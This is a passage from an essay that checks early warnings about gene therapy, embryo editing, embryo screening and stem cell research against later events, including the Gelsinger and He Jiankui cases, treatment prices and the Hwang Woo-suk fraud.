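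In 2002 the Paris team found leukaemia in one of the boys. Within about six years of treatment, five of the 20 had developed it, and one had died. In most of these cases the virus had inserted itself near *LMO2*, a gene that drives the growth of white blood cells, and switched it on.

The President's Commission had come close to predicting this 20 years earlier. It imagined a new gene disrupting an existing one, whereas the retrovirus mostly switched an existing one on. In both cases, the harm comes from DNA inserted in the wrong place. The researchers also knew of the risk but thought it was small, partly because earlier patients treated with retroviruses had not developed cancer. Regulators paused similar trials after the first cases, and researchers built new viruses without the strong genetic switch that had activated *LMO2*. The warning did not prevent the leukaemias, but it gave doctors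 a good idea of what to look for.

The redesign reduced the danger but did not eliminate it. By August 2025, ten of the 67 boys in trials of Skysona, a gene therapy for a fatal brain disease, had developed blood cancers, and the FDA restricted the therapy's use. Immune reactions and liver damage also remain problems. Two teenagers died of liver failure in 2025 after receiving Elevidys, an AAV treatment for muscular dystrophy. In January 2026 the FDA halted trials of two other AAV treatments because a child treated with one of them four years earlier had a brain tumour.

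### Cures that few can buy

In 1982 people hoped that gene splicing would make scarce medicines plentiful. The President's Commission gave the example of interferon, an antiviral protein that cost $20,000 to $30,000 per cancer patient when companies extracted it from donated blood. Gene therapies, however, have been expensive. Casgevy, the first approved CRISPR treatment, disables a genetic switch in blood stem cells so that people with sickle cell disease make a healthy form of haemoglobin again. It launched in the United States in December 2023 at a list price of $2.2 million. Lenmeldy, a treatment for a fatal childhood nerve disease, followed in 2024 at $4.25 million.

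Rarity explains part of the high price. Suppose a company spends $500 million developing a treatment. If 50,000 patients use it, each has to cover $10,000, but if only 250 do, each has to cover $2 million. Sickle cell disease is not that rare, though, with about 100,000 patients in the United States. Casgevy is also expensive because the company has to process each patient's own cells, and because it sets the price by comparison with the cost of a lifetime of hospital care.

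That comparison may be fair, but an insurer has to pay now for savings that may come decades later, perhaps to a different insurer. In 2025, 33 American states joined a federal programme that ties payment for sickle cell gene therapies to whether they work. The programme doesn't help patients in sub-Saharan Africa, where most people with the disease live and few hospitals could provide the chemotherapy and long inpatient care that Casgevy requires.

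Several companies have also given up on treatments that work. Bluebird bio withdrew Zynteglo, for the blood disorder that Cline had tried to treat, from Germany in 2021 after price talks failed, and then left Europe. Pfizer dropped its haemophilia treatment Beqvez in 2025, a year after its American approval, because demand was weak. GSK transferred Strimvelis, for another immune deficiency, to Orchard Therapeutics, which stopped investing in it. In 2023 an Italian charity, Fondazione Telethon, took it over so that children could still get it.

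The problem is worst when a treatment fits only one person. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, who had CPS1 deficiency, a rare disorder that lets ammonia build up, as Gelsinger's did. In six months they and their partners designed a base editor to correct one of his mutations. They delivered it in tiny droplets of fat instead of a virus, so they could repeat the dose. After three doses he could eat more protein and needed less medicine, though it is too early to call him cured.

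His doctors estimated that the treatment cost about as much as a liver transplant, roughly $800,000, but companies had donated much of the work and public grants had paid for research behind it. Few families could count on such support. In February 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on how to approve such treatments using evidence from very few patients. The guidance may make them cheaper to develop, but it doesn't require anyone to pay for them.

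The early writers predicted part of this. The religious leaders of 1980 asked whether profit should decide distribution. The President's Commission asked who would benefit, but mostly discussed the fair distribution of engineered intelligence. In a footnote, it acknowledged critics who feared that corporations would control access through patents and trade secrets, and replied that governments had committed the worst abuses of genetics. The RAC's working group included a question about cost in its draft, but the RAC had no power over prices.

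None of these writers described a company abandoning a cure, though they could have. Companies were already neglecting drugs for rare diseases, which led Congress to pass the Orphan Drug Act in December 1982, a month after *Splicing Life* appeared.

### Did the review bodies prevent something worse?

The early warnings may have prevented worse disasters by leading to the creation of the RAC, and the RAC's policy on heritable changes looks like the best evidence for this. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan counted more than 200 approved gene therapy protocols worldwide by about 1997, all of them somatic. But he also recalls that in the 1980s nobody could make heritable changes safely, and that it was hard even to think of a patient who would need them. The RAC had mostly refused to consider something that nobody was ready to do. Its policy also did not bind privately funded researchers.

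Scientists still cannot engineer intelligence or character in an adult, which explains the lack of genetically enhanced people at least as well as good oversight does.

The RAC may have done more good by slowing doctors like Cline. The surgeon Steven Rosenberg, who led the first approved transfer of a foreign gene into a patient, describes the committee's review of the trial in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*. After a split vote in 1988, the NIH director insisted on unanimity, which Rosenberg found strange. His team supplied more data and won approval by 13 votes to none, with one abstention. Rifkin then sued, warning of a world in which "the disabled, minorities and workers will be genetically engineered". Rosenberg treated the first patient in May 1989. The review delayed the trial and made the researchers show more evidence, but nobody has shown that it saved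 a patient from harm.

In Gelsinger's case, the RAC identified the right danger and secured a change to the protocol, but the change did not last. The case does not show that the reviewers averted a disaster, but it suggests that public review can catch real hazards only if reviewers keep the authority to enforce their decisions.

### The score

| Harm | Who warned of it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
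| Gene therapy leads to enhancement or to acceptance of heritable changes | President's Commission, 1982; religious leaders, 1983 | Undecided |
| Inserted DNA disturbs a patient's own genes and causes disease | President's Commission, 1982 | Hit |
| Commercial interests compromise researchers | President's Commission, 1982 | Hit, narrowly |
| The immune system attacks the virus and the patient dies | Specialists in journals, mid-1990s | Hit, but late |
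| Profit decides who gets treatment | Religious leaders, 1980 | Hit, narrowly |
| Companies abandon treatments that work | No prominent warning | Miss |

No regulator has approved heritable editing in more than 35 years of somatic gene therapy, which counts against the claim that gene therapy has no logical stopping place. A scientist in China did edit embryos in 2018, but not as an extension of any approved treatment. The claim can't be settled yet because there is still no safe way to improve healthy people, which would be the real temptation.

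Two of the warnings predicted only part of the problem that came. The commissioners foresaw the conflict of interest, but not that a patient might die in a trial that had one. The religious leaders wrote about patented life forms in general and did not imagine a treatment priced in the millions.

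## Editing and selecting human embryos

In January 2015, David Baltimore and Paul Berg met a group of scientists, lawyers and bioethicists in Napa, California, to discuss human genetic engineering, which the two had kept off the agenda at Asilomar forty years earlier. CRISPR had made embryo editing look easy. Researchers had already edited monkey embryos, and there were rumours that someone had tried it with human ones. An edit to a one-cell embryo can end up in every cell of the body, including the eggs or sperm.

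### The warnings of March 2015

On 12 March, *Nature* published the blunter of that month's two warnings, *Don't edit the human germ line*. Lanphier, Urnov and colleagues (2015) asked scientists to agree not to alter the DNA of human embryos, even for research. Edward Lanphier chaired the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents companies, research institutes and patient groups. Fyodor Urnov worked at Sangamo BioSciences, which was developing treatments that edit patients' own cells.

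The early warnings included specific technical predictions. CRISPR might cut only one of an embryo's two copies of a gene, or the cell might start dividing before the correction was complete. The embryo would then be a mosaic, with the edit in only some of its cells. Researchers had already seen such mosaics in rats, cattle, sheep and pigs. A larger dose of the cutting enzyme would correct more copies of the gene but also raise the risk of cuts in the wrong places. Because a clinic can test only some of an embryo's cells, people might not know the full effects until after the birth, or until years later.

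They also warned that people could exploit the research for enhancement, and that a public outcry could hold back the treatments that Sangamo and others were developing for patients. They wrote that testing IVF embryos and implanting a healthy one was already a much better option for couples who risked passing on a disease.

A week later, the Napa group published a milder statement in *Science*, *A Prudent Path Forward* (Baltimore, Berg and colleagues, 2015). They wanted research to continue but asked scientists to "strongly discourage" any attempt to make a baby from an edited embryo, even in countries with lax rules, while governments and the public discussed the matter. They listed two technical dangers: edits in the wrong place, and correct edits with unintended consequences, since nobody fully understands how genes, environment and disease interact. They mentioned the slippery slope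 from cures to enhancement as a long-standing public concern but did not say how likely they thought it was.

Readers disagreed about how strict the Napa group had been. The trade magazine GEN thought the group's article essentially advocated a ban on clinical use. In *A Tipping Point on Human Germline Modification?*, the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group opposed to heritable editing, called its tone "more permissive" than that of the *Nature* article. Robert Pollack, who had objected to Janet Mertz's virus experiment in 1971, thought the response too modest for the size of the problem, and wrote a letter to *Science* titled *Eugenics Lurk in the Shadow of CRISPR* (2015).

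Some philosophers thought even the case for a pause was weak. In *Germ-line editing*, Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu replied to Lanphier's group that many technologies, including IVF, had unpredictable effects on future generations when doctors introduced them. This is a fair answer to the general complaint about unpredictability, but it doesn't address the specific complaint about mosaics, which rested on experiments in four species.

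Lanphier's group had also expected someone to publish an experiment on human embryos soon, and a Chinese team did so five weeks later, in April 2015. The team reported that it had tried to correct the mutation behind a blood disorder in 86 embryos that could not have developed into babies. CBHD's *CRISPR update* notes that the edit worked in only four. The team also found mosaic embryos, whose cells did not all carry the same genetic changes, and cuts at unintended places in the DNA.

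### From a halt to a list of conditions

In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese academies held an international summit in Washington. Its organisers concluded that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Their published statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (Thrasher, Baltimore and colleagues), called for a continuing international forum that would include patients, people with disabilities and faith leaders as well as scientists.

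It is hard to say what would count as consensus. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country favoured gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth. But majorities in 16 of those countries called research on gene editing a misuse of technology, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*.

In February 2017, a committee of the US National Academies wrote that clinical trials might be permissible if they met a long list of criteria, which no longer included broad societal consensus. The American Society of Human Genetics published a shorter list the same year: a compelling medical reason, supporting evidence, an ethical justification and a transparent public process. In July 2018 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British institute, went further and declined to limit editing to disease.

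| Who | What they expected could go wrong | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Lanphier and colleagues, March 2015 | Mosaics, stray cuts, effects that appear only after birth, enhancement, public outcry | No editing of embryos, with open discussion if a compelling case arose |
| Baltimore and colleagues, March 2015 | Edits in the wrong place, unintended effects of edits in the right place | No clinical use during a public discussion; research continues |
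| Summit organisers, December 2015 | Mosaics, stray edits, changes that nobody can remove from the population, inequality, coercion | Proof of safety and broad societal consensus |
| US National Academies, February 2017 | The same technical failures, and a spread to enhancement | A serious disease, no reasonable alternative, a gene version already common in healthy people, strict oversight, follow-up over generations |
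| Nuffield Council, July 2018 | Discrimination and social division | Consistency with the future child's welfare, and with social justice and solidarity |

### He Jiankui's experiment

By the time the Nuffield Council published its report, a woman in China was pregnant with edited twins. He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, had begun assembling a team in June 2016, according to Chinese investigators. (He is the family name.)

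The team targeted *CCR5*, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter white blood cells. Some people, mostly of European descent, inherit a version of the gene with 32 letters missing, and those with two such copies are highly resistant to HIV. The team recruited couples in which the man had the virus and the woman did not. It used a clinical procedure that washes sperm to remove the virus, so the babies were in little danger of catching it from their fathers. The edit was meant to protect the children from infection later in life, but people without a working *CCR5* are more likely to become seriously ill from West Nile virus.

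None of the edits reproduced the natural version. One twin had a DNA letter added to one copy of the gene and four letters missing from the other, which probably disabled both. Her sister had 15 letters missing from one copy and an unchanged second copy, so HIV could probably still infect her. The team knew this before the transfer because it had tested the embryos. Both girls also showed signs of being mosaics, meaning that their cells did not all carry the same edits. Nobody had studied these particular changes before, so their effectiveness and any other effects were unknown.

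He Jiankui's consent form described the work as an "AIDS vaccine development project". It offered each couple fertility treatment worth about $40,000, required them to repay the cost if they withdrew after the embryo transfer, and disclaimed responsibility for unintended edits. He Jiankui, who is not a medical doctor, helped obtain the couples' consent.

He Jiankui claimed to have approval from a private hospital's ethics committee. The hospital denied giving it, and provincial investigators concluded that he had forged the papers. Chinese rules kept men with HIV out of fertility treatment, so the team had other men give blood in their place. A court later found that the team had deceived the doctors who implanted the embryos. He Jiankui did not register the trial until November 2018, after the twins' birth.

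Several American scientists knew at least part of the plan. Michael Deem, He Jiankui's former doctoral supervisor at Rice University, told the Associated Press that he was present when couples gave consent, though his lawyers later said he had done no human research on the project. Matthew Porteus and William Hurlbut, both at Stanford, had argued against it. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello replied that the editing put the child's health at risk and that he would rather not hear more, but he remained an adviser to one of He Jiankui's companies until the news broke. None of these scientists went public, and it was not obvious whom they should have told. In 2021 a World Health Organization expert committee recommended a system for reporting such experiments.

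*MIT Technology Review* broke the story on 25 November 2018, just before the second international summit opened in Hong Kong, where He Jiankui defended the work. On 30 December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and gave two colleagues shorter sentences. The court also fined him three million yuan, about $430,000 at the time, and revealed that a third edited baby had been born, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*.

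### How the predictions did

The technical predictions of 2015 came true in the first children born from edited embryos. It is less clear whether the edits have harmed them. The bioengineer Krishanu Saha told Scientific American that some people treat the twins as evidence of safety because nobody has reported any problems. That is weak evidence, because there are only three children and nobody has published an independent examination of them. It would also take decades to find out whether an edit had shortened their lives.

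People had feared that embryo editing would begin with grave diseases and gradually extend to enhancing healthy children. The first known use, in Shenzhen, was already past that starting point, because the embryos had no disease. Scientists said at the time that the change amounted to enhancement, according to *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* (Mullin, 2025), though others would call it prevention, like a vaccine. Nobody has yet shown that this use led to another.

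Lanphier's group correctly predicted an outcry but was wrong about its effect. Research on editing patients' cells continued, and American regulators approved Casgevy five years after the scandal. The group had urged scientists to explain the difference between editing patients and editing embryos, which may have helped. But there is no sign that the article stopped regulators or investors from abandoning work on patients' cells.

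Baltimore's group came closest to foreseeing a secret clinical experiment within three years. They worried about attempts in countries with lax rules, and China's guidelines forbade such pregnancies but carried little threat of punishment. But neither their article nor the one by Lanphier's group described a scientist who would forge an approval, or colleagues abroad who would disapprove and keep quiet. The remedies both groups proposed suggest that they weren't expecting a secret experiment. Lanphier's group thought a voluntary moratorium could be effective, and Baltimore's relied on discouragement and open discussion. Such measures had worked in 1974, when few laboratories could do the experiments and most of the people involved knew one another. But by 2015, as Baltimore's group wrote, any researcher with a knowledge of molecular biology could use CRISPR.

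Critics also blame the later reports, arguing that by replacing "no" with "not unless", the committees told ambitious scientists that heritable editing was coming and someone would be first. He Jiankui did claim to have followed the American academies' criteria, but on any ordinary reading his experiment failed nearly all of them. The children had no serious disease to prevent, sperm washing was a reasonable alternative, the edits matched no version of the gene known to be safe, and there was no real oversight.

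He Jiankui's team formed eight months before the academies published their report, so the report can't have given him the idea. But the forged ethics approval was dated March 2017, about three weeks after the report appeared. The report may have encouraged a man who had already made up his mind, or given him an excuse. The lesson for people who write such lists is that readers can take "permissible if" to mean "permissible", and that conditions are of little use if nobody has the job of checking them.

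### Moratoria and companies

In March 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical use of heritable genome editing, lasting perhaps five years. Governments did not adopt one. In 2020 an international commission set out what a responsible first use would require and found it "difficult to envision" how a clinic could confirm that every cell of an embryo had the right edit. In 2023 the organisers of the third summit still saw no adequate evidence of safety.

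In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which Lanphier had chaired in 2015, called for a ten-year moratorium. They estimated that understanding the risks would take "much more than a decade", Undark reports.

Some entrepreneurs wanted to move faster. That summer Cathy Tie announced a company called Manhattan Project, later renamed Manhattan Genomics. NPR (2025) described it as the first company to announce publicly that it would try to make gene-edited babies. Tie promised to work "in the light, with transparency". Bootstrap Bio, in California, wanted to offer parents genes for height and intelligence. Preventive, a public benefit corporation co-founded by the scientist Lucas Harrington, says it is studying whether editing can safely prevent severe genetic diseases. Its investors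 include Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

Bootstrap Bio stopped work in late 2025, according to a press report collected by the Center for Genetics and Society. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie then started Origin Genomics in New York. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported in September that the company was testing its technology on cells in the laboratory.

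These companies face a legal obstacle in the United States. For about a decade, Congress has attached a rider to its spending bills that stops the FDA from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, and Bootstrap Bio looked at Próspera, a zone in Honduras with loose rules on clinical research, for trials in adults. Baltimore's group raised the problem of lax jurisdictions in 2015, and now companies with investors are considering them. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who was in that group, told NPR that Silicon Valley's habit of breaking things would harm babies if applied to reproduction.

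### A better editor

On 1 June 2026 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University posted a preprint that seemed to help the companies. In *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026) directly compared ordinary CRISPR with base editing, which changes single letters of DNA. Chinese researchers had tried base editing in discarded human embryos as early as 2017 (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017, *Highly efficient and precise base editing in discarded human tripronuclear embryos*). Egli's team targeted *PCSK9*, a gene that affects cholesterol, and two haemoglobin genes, because other researchers had studied these genes well. The team did not implant any of the embryos.

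In a first set of 25 cells, 19 had the intended change in both copies of *PCSK9*. Ordinary CRISPR often broke the chromosomes it cut, but the two targeted chromosomes stayed intact in all 117 base-edited cells the team checked. None of the 19 embryos injected with RNA instructions for making the editor got past the first few divisions, but 8 of the 25 injected with the finished protein at the same stage reached the later stages, about the point at which clinics transfer embryos.

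Seven of the nine embryos that the team examined for mosaicism still had it, meaning that their cells carried different versions of *PCSK9*. A fertilised egg has usually copied its DNA by the time of the injection, so the editor has to change four copies of the gene instead of two. If it misses one, the daughter cells differ.

A test before implantation can easily miss unedited cells. If a fifth of an embryo's cells lack the edit and a clinic removes five cells at random, there is about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five carry the edit and the embryo passes as fully edited.

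The Hastings Center's *Off Target* criticised the team for releasing the results before peer review, and news outlets for making the technique look safer than the evidence supported. The criticism looks stronger in hindsight. When *Nature* published the study in September, the title no longer included the words "without chromosomal alterations", according to the reference in AZoLifeSciences' *Human Embryos Repair Single-Strand DNA Damage Reliably but Fail at Double-Strand Breaks* (2026). The team now reported some large deletions, though far fewer than with ordinary CRISPR, and unpredictable changes at other sites. Egli concluded in Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* that nobody can yet edit embryos safely for the clinic. Lanphier's two main technical objections still hold after eleven years.

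### Who needs an edited embryo?

Even perfect embryo editing would have few medical uses, because most couples can test their embryos instead. If both parents carry one faulty copy of a gene and the disease requires two, each embryo has a 75% chance of not having the disease. With five embryos, the chance that at least one is free of it is 1 − 0.25⁵, or 99.9%. Testing fails only when every embryo would have the disease, for instance because both parents have two faulty copies. Undark cites an estimate, based on 19 disorders, that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States come from such couples. India may have up to 200 such couples with the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and sub-Saharan Africa may have thousands with sickle cell disease.

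At a meeting of enthusiasts in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, a co-founder of the company Nucleostream, showed a slide that read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". He told the audience that nearly everyone in the room wanted a smarter baby.

If the medical market is tiny, a company that needs customers has a reason to aim at enhancement from the start. The slippery-slope argument, in which a large and respectable medical market comes first and then expands, may therefore have the order wrong. Ben Hurlbut, who studies the politics of science at Arizona State University, expects many enhancement customers to be reluctant. He imagines a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and feels obliged to change a child's skin colour.

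### Choosing instead of changing

Parents can already pay to select embryos for certain traits without editing them. A trait such as height depends on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Researchers estimate these effects from the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people and add them up into a polygenic score. A company can calculate this score for each embryo from an IVF cycle, and the parents choose which to implant.

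The fears of the 1990s were mostly about genetic engineering. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 forbids any deliberate change to the genes of descendants, and its official commentary describes a fear that people would modify the genome to produce individuals with chosen characteristics. The convention's rule about using fertility treatment to choose a child covers only sex. In 2015 Lanphier's group recommended embryo testing as the safe alternative to editing and did not ask what else parents might test for.

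Some authors anticipated that parents would choose embryos by their predicted traits. Jacques Testart, a French biologist whose work led to his country's first IVF birth in 1982, wrote repeatedly in the 1980s and 1990s that embryo testing would bring a new, medical eugenics. He expected the testing to expand from grave diseases to ordinary weaknesses as clinics produced more embryos and the tests improved. In *Remaking Eden* (1997), the Princeton biologist Lee Silver imagined parents comparing the predicted traits of their embryos, though his best-known prediction was of a genetically engineered upper class. In 2001 Julian Savulescu, later a critic of the moratorium, argued that parents ought to select the embryo likely to have the best life, and that this included selecting for intelligence.

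Genomic Prediction, a New Jersey company founded in 2017, was the first to sell polygenic screening. It tested embryos for risks such as diabetes and heart disease, and the first known child selected this way was born in 2020. The company also helped to fund Egli's experiment. Orchid began offering whole-genome reports on embryos in 2023, at $2,500 each. In 2025 Nucleus Genomics advertised a $5,999 service that included predictions of height and IQ. *The Guardian* reported in 2024 that another company, Heliospect Genomics, had offered couples a gain of more than six IQ points, at up to $50,000 for testing 100 embryos.

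How much can selection do? If embryos' scores follow a bell curve, the expected gain over picking an embryo at random is roughly

gain = *E*ₙ × σ × √(*R*²/2)

Here σ is the spread of the trait in the population (15 points for IQ), and *R*² is the share of the variation that the score predicts. The formula divides by two because siblings differ less in their genes than strangers do. *E*ₙ is how far above average the best of *n* embryos should be, in standard deviations: 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. If a score predicts 10% of the variation in IQ, choosing the best of five embryos gains about 4 points, the best of ten about 5, and the best of a hundred about 8. Most IVF cycles produce far fewer than a hundred embryos, and some of those transferred don't lead to a birth.

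In 2019 the geneticist Shai Carmi and his colleagues estimated that selecting embryos by genetic score would produce an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 centimetres of height. The real gains may be smaller, because scores for intelligence predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. The team also studied 28 large families with grown children, and the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven.

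Carmi and others later estimated that choosing the lowest-risk embryo of five might cut the risk of schizophrenia by up to about half. Because the usual risk is around 1%, at most about five children in every thousand would benefit. The scores also work less well for people without European ancestry, since most of the data comes from Europeans. All these figures are calculations, and the oldest children selected this way are about six, too young to show whether anyone has avoided heart disease. In 2021, the European Society of Human Genetics called the practice unproven and unethical.

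Parents are buying embryo testing anyway. NPR (2026) interviewed a couple who used Herasight, another of these companies, mainly to avoid passing on a disease that leaves people dependent on insulin. The husband found it "kind of trippy" that they could also look at hair and eye colour, and his wife said the testing gave them a sense of peace. Testart had largely expected this pattern, in which parents seek testing because of medical worries and the same report also covers other traits.

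### The score

| Harm | Who warned of it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Editing makes uneven or unplanned changes to a child's DNA | Lanphier's group and Baltimore's group, 2015 | Hit |
| Those changes make the children or their descendants ill | Lanphier's group, 2015 | Undecided |
| Someone starts a pregnancy with edited embryos before it is safe | Baltimore's group, 2015 | Hit, narrowly |
| A scientist evades review by fraud while colleagues who know stay silent | No prominent warning | Miss |
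| Public outcry holds back gene editing in patients | Lanphier's group, 2015 | False alarm |
| Embryo editing spreads from disease to enhancement | Lanphier's group, 2015 | Undecided |
| Parents choose their children's traits by genetic engineering | President's Commission, 1982; Council of Europe, 1997 | Different route |
| Parents choose their children's traits by testing embryos | Testart, 1980s and 1990s | Hit |

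The warning from Baltimore's group only narrowly counts as a hit, because the group asked scientists to discourage such attempts but did not predict that one would occur. The false alarm is the clearest verdict in the table, because the predicted outcry came without damaging patients' treatments.

The last two rows describe one development, so it counts once among the problems that arose. It has been mild so far. Parents are paying to choose traits, but a gain of a few IQ points, if it is real, falls far short of the hereditary upper class that Silver imagined. More accurate genetic scores would raise the gain, as would a way to make eggs from skin cells, which could give a couple hundreds of embryos to choose from.

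## Embryonic stem cells and the clinics that sell unproven treatments

Before anyone could edit a human embryo, ethicists argued about whether scientists should destroy embryos for their cells. The dispute began in earnest in 1998 and continued through two American presidential elections. In the same years, businesses began selling injections of other stem cells, mostly from patients' own fat and bone marrow. There was little evidence that the injections worked, and some patients lost their sight.

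### How researchers obtain the cells

A stem cell can copy itself and turn into more specialised cells. Adult stem cells, such as those in bone marrow, normally make only a few cell types. Doctors have transplanted the blood-forming ones for decades to treat leukaemia. Embryonic stem cells are pluripotent, meaning they can turn into any type of cell in the body. They come from an embryo about five days old, a hollow ball of one or two hundred cells, and removing them destroys the embryo. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first grew human embryonic stem cells in 1998, from embryos that fertility patients had donated.

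Scientists hoped to turn embryonic stem cells into nerve cells for people with Parkinson's disease, or insulin-making cells for people with diabetes. But a patient's immune system might reject cells from a stranger's embryo. Cloning by nuclear transfer could avoid this. Researchers take the nucleus out of an egg, put in the nucleus of one of the patient's body cells and prompt the egg to divide. The resulting embryo has the patient's genes. In research cloning, scientists take the embryo apart after about five days for its stem cells. If they put it in a womb instead, it might become a baby who is the patient's genetic twin. Scottish researchers used nuclear transfer to clone Dolly the sheep in 1996, and she was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs.

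Induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells can be made without an egg or an embryo. Shinya Yamanaka's team in Kyoto tested 24 genes that they thought kept embryonic stem cells pluripotent, and found that adding four of them could turn a mouse's skin cells back into pluripotent cells. They published the result in 2006, and in November 2007 Yamanaka's team and Thomson's both reported doing the same with human cells.

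### What the commissions warned of

After scientists announced Dolly's birth in February 1997, President Clinton gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission (NBAC) 90 days to advise him on human cloning. In *Cloning Human Beings*, the commissioners concluded that nobody should try to make a child this way, mainly because the technique was too dangerous for the child. They thought other objections, such as the fear that parents would treat cloned children as products, needed more public debate. They asked Congress for a ban that it would have to review after a few years, but Congress never passed one.

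In 1999 NBAC supported federal funding for research on embryos left over from fertility treatment, but not on embryos made for research. It concluded that destroying even leftover embryos was justified only if scientists could not do the work in a less troubling way.

President George W. Bush was stricter, and in August 2001 he limited federal funding to stem cell lines that already existed. That November he created the President's Council on Bioethics, chaired by Leon Kass, a doctor and philosopher who had long opposed human cloning. In 2002 all the Council's members rejected cloning to make babies. Ten of the 17 also wanted a four-year moratorium on research cloning, while seven would have allowed it under regulation. The majority objected to making embryos to destroy them. They also feared that research cloning would lead to cloned babies and endanger the women who supplied eggs.

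Bush had made the most specific forecast in a speech that April. Once laboratories had cloned embryos, he said, someone would implant one, and policing could not prevent it. If the treatments worked, every patient would need a personal clone, which would create a huge national market in eggs. Some people who disagreed with him about abortion also worried about the demand for eggs. Judy Norsigian, of the women's health group behind *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, told a Senate committee in 2002 that the drugs used to extract eggs posed poorly studied risks.

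The destruction of embryos was a different sort of problem because it was already happening. People disagreed about whether it was wrong, and no later event could settle that.

### The scientists who accused the Council

On 27 February 2004 the White House ended the Council terms of Elizabeth Blackburn, a cell biologist, and William May, an ethicist. A week later Blackburn and Janet Rowley, a geneticist who was still a member, accused the Council in *Reason as Our Guide* (2004) of presenting science incompletely in two recent reports. They said the Council had refused to make changes they requested to one of the reports, *Beyond Therapy*.

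Their main complaint about the other report, *Monitoring Stem Cell Research*, was that it blurred the difference between embryonic and adult stem cells. Years of animal research had shown what embryonic cells could do, but among adult cells, scientists understood only the blood-forming ones well. In many experiments, other adult cells seemed to turn into a wide range of tissues, but some might have fused with cells already there. The most exciting candidate was a bone marrow cell that seemed able to become almost any type of cell, but other laboratories had not reproduced that finding despite "considerable effort". The distinction mattered politically because opponents of embryo research often argued that adult cells made such research unnecessary.

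They also objected that *Beyond Therapy* raised the prospect of parents selecting embryos for intelligence, which they thought "highly unlikely" and perhaps not even feasible.

Kass denied in the *Washington Post* that the Council played politics with science. In *Ethereal Ethics* (2004), the British biologist Robin Lovell-Badge sided with Blackburn and Rowley. He said that Britain had debated embryo research since the mid-1980s with better information and more independent advisers. He saw no point in being "too speculative", since nobody could predict what people would later find acceptable, and heart transplants and IVF had horrified many people at first. In *Beyond Therapy …* (2004), the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer regretted Blackburn's dismissal but thought she and Rowley were avoiding the question. He argued that scientists should not "seek refuge in present-day uncertainties".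 If research on ageing succeeded and people lived twice as long, human life would change, and he thought the Council was entitled to ask whether that was good.

Both sides were partly right. Blackburn and Rowley were right to be cautious about adult cells, and in 2024 *Nature* retracted the best-known paper on the versatile marrow cell. But companies now sell the embryo selection that Blackburn and Rowley thought might not be feasible. Lovell-Badge had called fears about it "ridiculous", arguing that a normal IVF cycle yields too few embryos to screen for more than two or three genetic traits.

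His arithmetic was correct for parents who insist on getting every gene they want. If each embryo has a one-in-two chance of carrying each desired gene, a couple needs about 8 embryos to expect one with three such genes, and about 1,000 to expect one with ten. Companies that use polygenic scores avoid this problem by picking the available embryo with the highest score. The gains are small, so the scientists were right that nobody could order a clever child, but wrong to conclude that nobody would sell parents a way to try for one.

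### Hwang Woo-suk and the eggs

In February 2004 Hwang Woo-suk, a veterinary scientist at Seoul National University, reported the first stem cells from a cloned human embryo. His team said it had used 242 eggs. The next year he claimed 11 more cell lines, matched to individual patients, from only 185 eggs. Even at that success rate, treating 100,000 patients would have taken about 1.7 million eggs, so Bush's arithmetic was reasonable, assuming each patient would need a clone.

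A journalist at *Nature* reported in May 2004 that a junior member of Hwang's laboratory had said she was one of the egg donors. The laboratory member then retracted her statement. Hwang denied that anyone in his laboratory had donated eggs until November 2005, when he admitted that two of his junior researchers had done so. A university panel found that he had asked women in his laboratory to sign egg donation forms, that he had fabricated the results in both papers, and that he had no stem cells from cloned embryos.

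Hwang's team had used more than 2,000 eggs from over 100 women, many of whom had received money. A woman providing eggs takes hormones that make her ovaries swell and occasionally cause serious illness, then a doctor collects the eggs with a needle. In 2009 a Korean court convicted him of embezzlement and of breaking the law on buying eggs.

Critics of research cloning expected that poor women would supply eggs for money. They said less about how hard it would be for a junior scientist to refuse the head of her laboratory. None of them warned that a celebrated scientist might take the eggs and fabricate the results.

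### Fewer embryos and no clones

Reprogramming removed most of the reason for research cloning, because it could produce cells matched to a patient from a piece of skin. It also largely met NBAC's 1999 condition that scientists use a less troubling method if they had one. Scientists kept using embryonic cells as the standard for comparison and in some of the first trials. iPS cells have also raised new questions, including some about the tissues and embryo models that scientists grow from them.

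A team in Oregon finally obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, when few laboratories still wanted them. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned baby. Clonaid, a company founded by a religious sect that believes aliens created humanity, announced one in December 2002 but never produced DNA evidence. In 2018 Chinese researchers reported the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. They transferred 79 embryos made from fetal cells into 21 surrogate mothers, and two healthy monkeys were born, a success rate that would deter most people who want a child.

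### Injections for sale

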